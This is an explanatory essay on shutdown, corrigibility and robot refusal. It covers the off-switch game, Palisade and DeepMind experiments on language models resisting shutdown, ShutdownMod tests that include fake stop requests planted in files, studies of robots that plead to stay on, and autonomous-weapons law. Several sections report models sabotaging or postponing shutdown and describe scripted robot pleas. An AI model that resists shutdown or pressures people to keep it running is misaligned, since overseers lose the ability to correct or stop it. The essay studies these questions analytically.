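Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In an online exchange, reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he describes a hypothetical robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person may switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The best plan for getting the coffee then includes pressing that button, however unlikely the person is to interfere.

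To see why, let V be the value of the coffee to the agent, p the probability that the person switches it off before it gets there, and c the cost to the agent of preventing this. Leaving the person alone is worth (1 − p)V on average, and preventing the shutdown is worth V − c. The agent therefore interferes when

pV > c.

In Russell's problem c is zero, so any p above zero is enough.

Most of the objections in the exchange are arguments that c would be large. The neuroscientist Tony Zador points out that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, says that designers would have to be very stupid to leave safeguards out of the robot's objective, and compares leaving them out to building cars without brakes. He also notes that the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.

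Russell replied that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives, and cited Facebook, which had to stop maximising clicks. A penalty for hurting people would also leave a robot some ways to keep itself switched on. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell answered that this was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

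The calculation doesn't show how large pV and c are for any real robot. A robot vacuum cleaner can't plan how to stop its owner from switching it off, while a more capable robot with a long job to finish has more to lose from a shutdown and more ways to prevent one.

### Obedience above survival

A robot that followed the Three Laws would shut down when ordered to, because the Second Law outranks the Third. Russell called the Third Law "strictly unnecessary" in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In his view, a machine should stay in working order because it is useful to people, so the aim of serving people already covers self-protection.

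Asimov's ranking also has a gap before anyone gives an order. Suppose a robot sees a technician walking towards its switch. Nobody has told it to stop yet, so the Second Law doesn't apply, and under a literal reading of the Third Law, it should lock the door. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) requires an agent to shut down on request and, separately, not to try to prevent the request.

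The First Law can override a shutdown order too. If a robot believes someone will be harmed unless it keeps working, the inaction clause requires it to refuse the order. The robot may be wrong about the danger, which may be why the technician wants to switch it off.

### The off-switch game

A robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone if it treated a person's decision to press the switch as evidence that the robot was about to do something wrong. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell worked out when this reasoning holds.

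In their game, the robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action with an unknown value to the person, U, and it has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

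Imagine a care robot that is about to move a heavy wardrobe for an elderly man. With probability 0.6 this is worth +10 to him. With probability 0.4 it is worth −20, because the wardrobe is propping up a loose shelf. The man knows which is true and the robot doesn't. The options have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Waiting, if the man judges perfectly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.
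- Waiting, if he makes the wrong choice 20 percent of the time: 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2.

A perfect judge blocks every bad action and allows every good one, so waiting is never worse than the other options. If the judge instead blocks a good action or allows a bad one with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 14e, which is better than switching off as long as e is below about 43 percent.

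Now suppose the robot is certain that moving the wardrobe is worth +10. Acting at once yields 10. Waiting for the man's decision also yields 10 if he judges perfectly, but only 8 if he errs 20 percent of the time. The robot gains nothing by waiting because, from its point of view, he can't tell it anything new and might stop a good action by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if a robot is certain of an action's value, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational.

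A robot can have a reason to bypass the man even when it is not completely certain:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

With these payoffs, the robot does better to bypass the fallible judge once its confidence passes 89 percent. But it may be overconfident. If it puts the probability at 95 percent when the true figure is 60 percent, it will move the wardrobe at an expected loss of 2, and the man won't be able to stop it.

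Sometimes a machine should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch, because it has little uncertainty about what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let Δ be the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option. Then

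Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × P(C).

Here s is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The more uncertain the robot is about the action's value, the more attractive waiting becomes, provided the person's choices depend on that value. If the robot treats being switched off as a random event unrelated to the action's value, s is zero and waiting has no advantage. In the wardrobe example, waiting for a man who decides by tossing a coin is worth −1.

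A designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then not know which action to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between a robot that resists correction and one that is too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) changes the game so that the person first communicates a preference and the robot estimates U from it. If the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about U. The paper therefore warns against building AI systems on machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty.

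The original game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, look behind the wardrobe and then decide for itself. In the game, the robot's objective and beliefs are written down as numbers. Nobody specifies a language model's goals this way, so researchers have to find out by experiment how it responds to a shutdown.

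### A robot dog with a red button

In February 2026, Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies risks from AI, tested whether a language model controlling a real robot dog would resist being switched off. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, the model saw through the dog's camera and sent it movement commands. The model's task was to patrol a room that contained a large red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". Pressing the button would shut the robot down at its next action.

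In 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and then acted to prevent the shutdown. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, it resisted less often, but still did so in some simulated trials.

Ten physical trials are too few to show that the real robot resisted less than the simulated one. If the true rate were 52 percent, the robot would still resist in three or fewer of ten trials about one time in seven. The test shows that a real robot can resist shutdown, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use or whether the model was protecting itself, the patrol or neither.

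### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

The robot-dog test followed earlier software experiments by Palisade, in which models had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message told the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down, which would prevent it from completing the task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a close copy of this test using the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted a trial as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. They ran each version 1,000 times:

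| Version of the test | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Clear instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

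OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 trials when given the priority instruction. Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that the model had been trying to finish what it took to be its main job, because its instructions didn't make clear which order took priority. In many of the trials where it didn't comply, its written reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

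The instruction that raised compliance from 84 to 100 percent changed the priority and also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because the model had sometimes done nothing, apparently as its way of accepting the shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore come from explaining how to comply. The researchers don't claim that the wording would work in other settings, and they don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

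A commenter on Google DeepMind's analysis objected that a model could obey instructions and still have an instrumental motive to resist shutdown. The model may work out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, but give more weight to a clear order. The commenter doubted that developers could write such an order for every harmful action that would help a model finish its task, and expected the motive to strengthen as developers train models on longer tasks.

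One of the researchers replied that a model may resist shutdown because it would interfere with a particular task, or because training has given the model a general tendency to preserve itself whenever it can. The researcher thought the first explanation was enough to account for the results. The commenter answered that the first motive was already worrying, because a model that thinks further ahead will find that staying on helps with many more tasks.

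The last row of the table is consistent with both accounts. A model with a general wish to survive should sometimes resist even after finishing its work, and none of the three models did. But if Omohundro's argument is right, a model would also comply at that point, as LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee implies. The experiment is decent evidence against a strong survival instinct, but much weaker evidence on whether models resist in order to finish a task.

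However, Palisade also found that models resisted more often when told that they would never run again, according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*. Google DeepMind's researchers found no such effect when they warned that the model would be replaced, but they tested this warning only together with the clear priority instruction, which may have masked any difference. A model that will never run again also can't return to its unfinished task, so the models in Palisade's test may have resisted in order to finish the task rather than to survive.

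### Large differences between models

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), the full journal version of Palisade's software study, reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to.

Thorstad reports that three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. Adding that instruction to the user's message reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of trials when told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2 percent when it was told that this instruction took priority over any other.

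Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues found this surprising. It is awkward for robot makers, because the system prompt is the natural place for a robot constitution.

Newer models mostly do better, though in a different test. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven current models by inserting stop requests into records of unfinished computer work and having the models continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from an authorised operator. In 63,000 trials across three sets of tasks, the average rate of non-compliance ranged from 0.8 to 3.6 percent. Qwen 3.8 27B, an openly available model, had the highest rate of any model, 11.7 percent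 on command-line tasks. These figures include models that asked for a delay or just kept working, so they don't measure sabotage.

Some models refused to stop even after confirming the signature. One of them, Kimi K3, postponed a scheduled shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. Omohundro's argument predicts this kind of reason, but it was not the most common one in every setting. On the command-line tasks, 39 percent of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons don't establish its motives.

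Suspicion can be justified, because a stop request may be fake. In a version of the test without signatures, the researchers hid fake stop requests in files that the models had to read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Anthropic's Fable 5 stopped for only one. But Fable 5 also failed to comply with 23 percent of the genuine unsigned requests on the command-line tasks, compared with 4 percent for Gemini. Anybody could easily sabotage a robot that obeys every stop request, but a robot that is hard to fool may ignore its owner. The Second Law raises the same problem of whose orders count.

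### How far the evidence goes

Thorstad argues that neither the theory nor the experiments show that it would be hard to shut down an AI system that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Staying on may help an agent achieve one of its goals, but it may have others, including respecting what people want. Without knowing how the agent weighs these goals, we can't infer that it will resist being switched off.

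He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running when nobody objects, but prefer to stop once asked. It can infer from the request that people don't want it to continue, and perhaps that continuing is dangerous, much as it can when someone presses the switch in the off-switch game.

Thorstad uses this point against a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the expected results of staying on will reliably try to prevent a shutdown. One condition is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with its shutdown button. An agent that respects people's wishes would not meet this condition once someone had asked it to stop. The theorem still applies to the coffee robot, whose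 only goal is the coffee.

Thorstad also objects that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which continuing did no significant harm, and that most of the resistance remaining after clear instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe for humanity from a maths test, but they are less reassuring about a robot in a hospital. A robot that ignores a stop request while pressing someone's arm against a wall can break the arm, and even a 2 percent failure rate would be far too high. Thorstad doesn't dispute that some systems resist shutdown in some situations.

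Thorstad's other concern is that preventing robots from resisting shutdown could make them less useful. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to be neutral about how long they run. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent collects coins on a grid for two moves, or for five if it steps on a button that extends the game. An ordinary agent learns to extend the game and collect both coins. A neutral agent extends the game only about half the time, however many more coins the longer game offers. A delivery robot trained this way might fail to recharge itself, so its owner could lose some of the self-protection that the Third Law was meant to provide.

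### A stop outside the model's reach

Engineers can install an emergency stop on a robot that works near people without first settling what motivates the model controlling it. If the stop shuts off the motors through a separate circuit that the model can't change or delay, the arm or wheels stop whatever the model outputs. AutoRT's robots had this kind of stop. The red button in Palisade's test offered less protection because the model could still act after someone pressed it.

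Such a stop works equally well whether the model is confused, faulty or protecting its task. It also avoids fake requests in files, although anyone who can reach the button can still press it for a bad reason.

Even a tamper-proof off switch works only if someone presses it, and a robot could act on the person instead of the switch, as the agent does in Russell's coffee problem. A mobile robot might stay a corridor's length away from its supervisor, block the way to a wall-mounted button, or plead with the person not to press it. A designer can make some of this harder by adding a wireless stop, or by requiring a person to hold down an enabling switch while the robot moves, as in hand guiding. With an enabling switch, the robot stops when the person lets go, but it can no longer work alone.

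An emergency stop acts only on the robot's body. If the model controlling the robot runs on a remote server, it may keep directing other robots after that one has stopped, so the operator needs a separate way to shut down the model.

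## How do people react to robots that protect themselves?

People may be slow to switch off a robot even when the off switch works. In experiments, people took longer to switch off a robot that had been clever and polite, and some left a robot on after it asked to be left on. An experimenter controlled these robots from another room, whereas Palisade's robot dog resisted shutdown without a person controlling it. The results are therefore about people's behaviour.

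### Switching off a robot that objects

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) takes its title from the song that the computer HAL sings in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* while an astronaut shuts it down. Participants spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The robot suggested colours to try, giving some participants good suggestions and others poor ones. It also either asked politely whether it could make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

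The experimenter then told each participant over a walkie-talkie to switch the robot off by turning a dial. The participants had read that this would erase its memory and personality forever. The robot immediately begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the dial turned.

All 38 participants in the analysis switched the robot off. On average, they took 34.5 seconds if it had been both clever and polite, 17.7 seconds if it had been only polite, 15.3 seconds if it had been only clever, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. Politeness explained about 16 percent of the variation in these times and cleverness about 11 percent, each calculated after excluding the variation explained by the other.

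Only eight people played with the clever, polite robot, so one person who waited an extra minute would raise that group's average by 7.5 seconds. Bartneck and colleagues urge "great care" with the results. The robot begged in every version of the experiment, so the experiment couldn't test what difference begging makes. The measured time included the begging, and some participants may just have been listening.

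Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested how people react when a robot objects to being switched off. They recruited 89 people and analysed data from 85, nearly all of them students. Each spent about ten minutes with a Nao humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about its own likes and dislikes with some participants, and kept strictly to the task with others. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half of the sessions, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

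Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the robot plead left it on (30 percent), compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent (2 percent). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is much less certain. With a sample of 43, the true figure for people who hear the plea could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 45 percent. The pleading may not have persuaded all thirteen. Some said they felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to act against its will, but others were curious about what it would do next, worried about pressing something wrong, or left it on because they had a choice.

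Most people switched the robot off. The table shows how many seconds passed, on average, between the end of the announcement or objection and when they first tried to switch it off.

| Earlier conversation | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Strictly about the task | 14.4 | 4.3 |

Overall, the objection raised the average time from 4.7 to 10.0 seconds and explained about 13 percent of the variation, leaving aside the other factors. Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to hesitate longest over the sociable robot. They suggest that an emotional plea from the businesslike robot clashed with the impression people had formed of it. The times in that group varied so widely that a few very slow people may account for much of the average. If the result holds up, a sudden plea from a factory robot could cause more delay than one from a companion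 robot.

Participants had to hold a button down to switch the robot off, and only 36 of the 71 who tried succeeded on the first attempt. Eleven needed help from the experimenter. The times in the table end at the first push, so they don't include the delay these difficulties caused.

A clear instruction from someone in charge may outweigh a robot's plea, which is a reason to tell workers in advance exactly when they must stop a machine. In the iCat experiment, the experimenter told people to switch the robot off, and everyone did. Horstmann's participants had a choice, and some left it on. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove much, but an earlier study by another team that included Bartneck supports the same conclusion. According to Horstmann and colleagues, that team repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot in place of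 the human victim. Every participant followed instructions to raise the electric shocks to the maximum of 450 volts, although they showed compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable. In Milgram's own version, 40 percent went that far.

In a 2024 experiment by Őrsi and colleagues, people with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay switched on, according to the summary in *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025).

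### A shutdown without a plea

Oberlender and Erel's experiment used an industrial-style arm that had no face and didn't speak. Forty undergraduates sorted screws for about two minutes while the arm leaned towards the screws and back, as if it were interested. The students then pressed a button to switch it off. For one group, all the motors cut out at once, as they do on most robots, while for the other, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors went off.

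All the participants described the movement as they would a living thing's. Most of those who saw the sudden cut talked as if the robot had died, while most of the others said it had gone to sleep. People also rated the folding arm as more likeable, more intelligent and more alive. But the researchers had first programmed the arm to seem interested in what each student was doing, so the result may not apply to an arm that welds all day and doesn't respond to people.

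Oberlender and Erel recommend that designers plan how a robot moves when it switches off. This would suit the normal stop in the 2025 factory standard, but it would be a bad idea for an emergency stop if folding made the arm take longer to become harmless. After a gentler shutdown, people might feel less guilty and press the switch sooner next time, or they might hesitate because the robot seems more alive. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people to switch the robot off a second time.

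### Children who hit a robot

Some people mistreat robots without being told to. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot in a Japanese shopping centre that children insulted, repeatedly blocked, and sometimes kicked and punched. The researchers built a statistical model of when abuse was likely. The robot used the model to predict abuse and moved towards adults before it started, which made abuse less frequent.

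The robot doesn't have to push past the children, threaten them or make them feel guilty, but it needs an adult nearby who is willing to restrain them. Retreating can also interfere with the robot's job. A few children could make it abandon a customer it is guiding to a shop, and they might enjoy chasing it. Because the robot acts on a prediction, it will also sometimes move away from children who only wanted to look at it.

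A robot can also protect itself by stopping play. Engineers gave one robot a shell, and when a child hits it, it pulls its head and limbs inside for a while. In an early trial, this reduced the hitting and kept the children interested if the pause was a suitable length. The robot doesn't need to move around the room, and the children can see what made it stop.

### How a robot can refuse an order

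An adult may also put a robot in danger, perhaps by giving an order without noticing a hazard. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, programmed a Nao to refuse some orders and explain why. They set out five questions that a robot should consider before accepting an order:

1. Does it know how to do the task?
2. Is it physically able to do it?
3. Can it do it now, given its other goals?
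4. Does its relationship to the speaker oblige it to obey?
5. Would the action break any rule about what is acceptable?

The program starts by checking whether the person's words are an order at all and whether the robot has a procedure for carrying it out. If not, the robot apologises and says that it doesn't know how. The program then deals with the speaker's authority and the acceptability of the action in a single rule:

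obliged to do X, and not permitted to leave X undone → adopt X as a goal.

A supervisor's order normally obliges the robot to act, although only an administrator can give certain orders. The robot may refuse if the action is unsafe, meaning that it might harm any agent, including the robot itself.

In the demonstration, the Nao stands near the edge of a table. It sits down and stands up when a person tells it to, and then the person orders it to walk forward. The program accepts the goal because it has no information yet about any danger. But the walking procedure begins by checking the sonar sensors, which detect no support ahead. The program cancels the walk and records the reason, and the robot says it can't walk forward because there is no support.

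When the person repeats the order, the program has already recorded the missing support, so it classes the walk as unsafe and rejects it without checking the sensors again. The robot says that walking forward is unsafe. When the person promises to catch it, the program makes an exception to its rule about edges, and the robot obeys the next order to walk.

The person's promise is enough to change the robot's decision, and Briggs and Scheutz's rules do not check whether the person is close enough to keep it. A prankster could therefore break the robot by lying. The explanations also came from cases the researchers had written by hand. Briggs and Scheutz presented the dialogue as a proof of concept and had not yet tested the mechanism with ordinary users.

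IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* says the demonstration swaps Asimov's Second and Third Laws, because the robot ignores orders that would lead it to harm itself. That is true of the first two refusals. But the person can still get the robot to walk by addressing its objection, and neither ordering of the laws provides for that.

Briggs, Williams and colleagues apply the same idea to "Runaround" in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*. They blame the crisis on poor communication more than on the laws. In their version, Speedy radios back that the gas near the pool could damage him. Donovan answers that the crew may die without the selenium, and Speedy goes ahead. The refusal takes a few seconds and lets Donovan supply the information he had left out.

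They also consider an order to walk off a cliff. If the person gave the order by mistake, an objection reveals the misunderstanding. If the person wants to destroy the robot, a refusal protects it for its owner and the rest of the team. This is a good argument for checking before an irreversible loss, but it is weaker when there is little time. If a robot must block a rolling trolley to save a child, asking its supervisor to confirm that it may get dented could take too long.

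### Do people accept a refusal?

In experiments that Briggs and colleagues describe, participants told a Nao robot to knock down towers of coloured drink cans. They had just seen it finish building the red one. When they told it to knock that tower down, it protested, and if they insisted, it began to show signs of distress. It gave in after three repeated requests. When other towers were still standing, nearly everyone responded to the protest by sending the robot to one of those instead. Many later came back to the red tower, but roughly a third to a half of the participants ended the task before the robot gave in.

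Later experiments produced the same effect with other robots, which makes it more convincing. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) compared a small humanoid with a robot that didn't look human and found no significant difference in how people behaved. *When Robots Object* (Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz) found that the protest could still work if the robot didn't speak it aloud. But the robot was protecting a pile of cans, so the results don't directly show how people respond when a robot protects itself. A hidden experimenter also decided when the robot would protest, so the experiments didn't test any program for making that choice.

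The wording of a refusal affects how people see the robot. In an online experiment by Briggs and colleagues, 58 Americans watched videos of Pepper, another humanoid, helping two people play the board game Battleship. When one player left the room, the other asked Pepper either for a hint or to look for money in the absent player's wallet. Pepper replied with a question, such as whether the player should really be asking for this, or with a rebuke that the request was wrong.

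Viewers found the rebuke too harsh a response to the request for a hint. They also found the question too mild a response to the request involving the wallet, though this result was less clear. The robot became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked the player who wanted a hint. Briggs and colleagues conclude that a robot that is unsure should probably choose the milder wording, at least if it is meant to stay likeable. But they also warn that if a robot asks for clarification about an unacceptable order instead of plainly rejecting it, it can suggest that it might carry out the order. By the same reasoning, a robot at the edge of a table should probably mention the drop before it asks whether the person really wants it to walk.

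### Warnings and pleas

The Nao on the table gives a reason that the person can check by looking at the edge. Its warning prevents damage and shows the person what the robot can't safely do. Saying that it is scared wouldn't give the person that information. In Horstmann's experiment, the robot's fear was scripted, and it worked because people tend to apply their social habits to machines that talk and respond.

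This makes pleading manipulative even when the robot's owner has a good reason to keep it on. Under the British principles of 2011, robots' emotional appeal should not be used to exploit vulnerable people. Horstmann's participants were mostly healthy young students who had known the robot for ten minutes, yet nearly a third of those who heard the plea left it on. A lonely person who has lived with a robot for years might find the plea harder to resist, but the experiments didn't include anyone like that.

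Pleading can also delay a necessary stop. In Horstmann's experiment, people who switched the robot off took 5.3 seconds longer on average when it objected. An arm moving at 250 millimetres per second, the reduced-speed limit for hand guiding, would travel 1.3 metres in that time. The delay would probably be shorter in an obvious emergency, because nobody in the laboratory was in danger and the participants had no reason to hurry. The effect could matter more when the danger is hard to see, for example when a technician has been told that a care robot's force sensor is faulty, but the robot seems to be working normally and asks to stay on.

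Pleading might be a cheap way for an owner to protect a robot from vandals, since a person who feels guilty may stop hitting it. The protests over the can tower suggest that this could work. But the robot could instead say that another blow will break its arm, or withdraw as the robot with the shell does. None of these experiments compared an emotional plea with a plain warning about the same damage, so they give no reason to think that the robot has to claim to be afraid.

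Bartneck and colleagues recommend making robots intelligent and agreeable so that people perceive them as alive. But these qualities also made their participants slower to turn the dial that switched the robot off. A designer who wants people to stop a robot quickly may therefore have to make it less lifelike, or at least keep it silent while someone reaches for the switch.

A robot has one good reason to object to being switched off, which is to protect someone. If it is lifting a patient and its arms will go limp without power, it should warn of the danger and start lowering the patient at once, without waiting for the person switching it off to agree.

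## Do rules against harming people have a place in autonomous weapons?

Unlike a care robot, a weapon may injure someone by working as its designers intended, so no weapon meant for use against people can follow Asimov's First Law. The British principles of 2011 avoided this problem by exempting national security from their rule against robots that harm people.

An army might try to keep the First Law by narrowing the definition of a human being. In Asimov's *Robots and Empire*, the robots of the planet Solaria recognise only people with a Solarian accent as human, so they attack visitors. An army that excluded enemy soldiers from the definition would have to include them again as soon as they surrendered. Its weapons would also rarely fire, because almost every strike carries some risk to a civilian.

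A few weapons come close to satisfying the law. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles protects the crew, and the missiles carry no people. A weapon conflicts with the law when it attacks people, or objects with people in or near them.

International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants but restricts how they choose and carry out attacks. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Lawyers call these rules distinction, proportionality and precautions.

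### A rocket launcher in a farmyard

Suppose a commander sends out a drone to search an area ten kilometres across and destroy any mobile rocket launcher it finds. The drone is an autonomous weapon system because, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. After 40 minutes, its camera picks out a long vehicle in a farmyard, 30 metres from a house.

Under the rule of distinction, the drone may attack a rocket launcher but not a farm lorry. Suppose its software recognises 95 percent of launchers and mistakes 2 percent of other large vehicles for launchers. In an area with 1,000 large vehicles, 20 of them launchers, the software will flag 19 launchers and about 20 lorries and farm machines, so roughly half of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. Attackers in doubt about an object that normally has a civilian use must presume that it is civilian,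 but the law doesn't set a percentage at which doubt ends.

People are harder to classify than vehicles. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A camera may detect raised hands, but it would have much more trouble identifying whether a man carrying a metal tube towards a vehicle is loading a rocket or repairing a drain.

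Suppose the vehicle really is a launcher and there are five people in the house. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can estimate the harm from the size of the warhead, the distance and the thickness of the walls. If each person has a 10 percent chance of being killed, the expected number of deaths is 0.5. A programmer could then write the rule as

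H ≤ k × A,

where H is the expected harm to civilians, A is the military advantage and k is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. The law supplies neither a unit for A nor a value for k. The advantage also depends on facts that the drone's camera can't show, such as whether the launcher is about to fire on a town or has run out of rockets. Lawyers generally ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available, and reasonable commanders can disagree.

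The rule of precautions requires attackers to verify the target, choose the weapon and timing that reduce harm to civilians, warn them if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. A program can quickly compare warheads and angles of approach. It may calculate that waiting for the launcher to reach an empty road would reduce the expected deaths almost to zero. But the launcher might fire before then, and somebody has to decide how much of that risk to accept to protect the family.

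| Rule | What software can calculate | What resists coding |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | How closely the vehicle resembles a launcher | Whether the man beside it is taking part in the fighting, and how much doubt is too much |
| Proportionality | The likely number of civilian deaths | The value of destroying the launcher, and how many deaths would be excessive |
| Precautions | Which warhead and angle would do the least damage | Whether it is reasonable to wait |

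Another difficulty is that a commander who releases the drone has to make these judgements in advance for every farmyard in the area, whereas one who already knows about the launcher can make them about one farmyard on one afternoon. A News points out that a person operating such a weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. The commander can foresee more if the area is small, the search is short and few civilians live there, so the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants limits on all three.

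### American and British policy

Engineers often describe human control by a person's position relative to a decision loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023), a primer from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, explains the three usual terms. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person supervises, which suits decisions that people would make too slowly. With a human out of the loop, it works independently, perhaps because it can't communicate with an operator regularly.

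The main American policy, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a human in the loop. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if one is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) describes drones in the Russia-Ukraine war that switch to artificial intelligence for the final approach. Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the directive if a person has already chosen the target, while the drone in the farmyard is autonomous.

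Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon, the target and the surroundings. A commander could exercise judgement without controlling the weapon by hand, by choosing the search area, the type of target and the time limit before launch.

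The directive requires three senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They review it again before it is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. Reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon can keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or request operator input. The weapon also needs realistic testing and a legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' reviews, but not the legal review, if the military need is urgent.

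Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. These include semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they don't select people as targets. The 2023 version also exempts supervised systems that protect unmanned vehicles. So American policy doesn't forbid machines that select people as targets, but it generally requires three senior officials to review them first.

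*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy paper from Britain's Ministry of Defence, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This looks stricter than the American directive, which mainly describes how to get an autonomous weapon approved. But the ministry adds that the involvement can consist of setting the weapon's operating limits in advance. The commander of the farmyard drone did that, so the drone might satisfy both policies.

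Supervision can also weaken when people trust a system too much and stop watching it closely, a problem Hobbs and Li discuss as automation complacency. American investigators found that this complacency was a major factor in the first fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian. An officer who has watched a drone correctly identify 200 launchers may not check the next one closely.

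### Arkin's ethical governor

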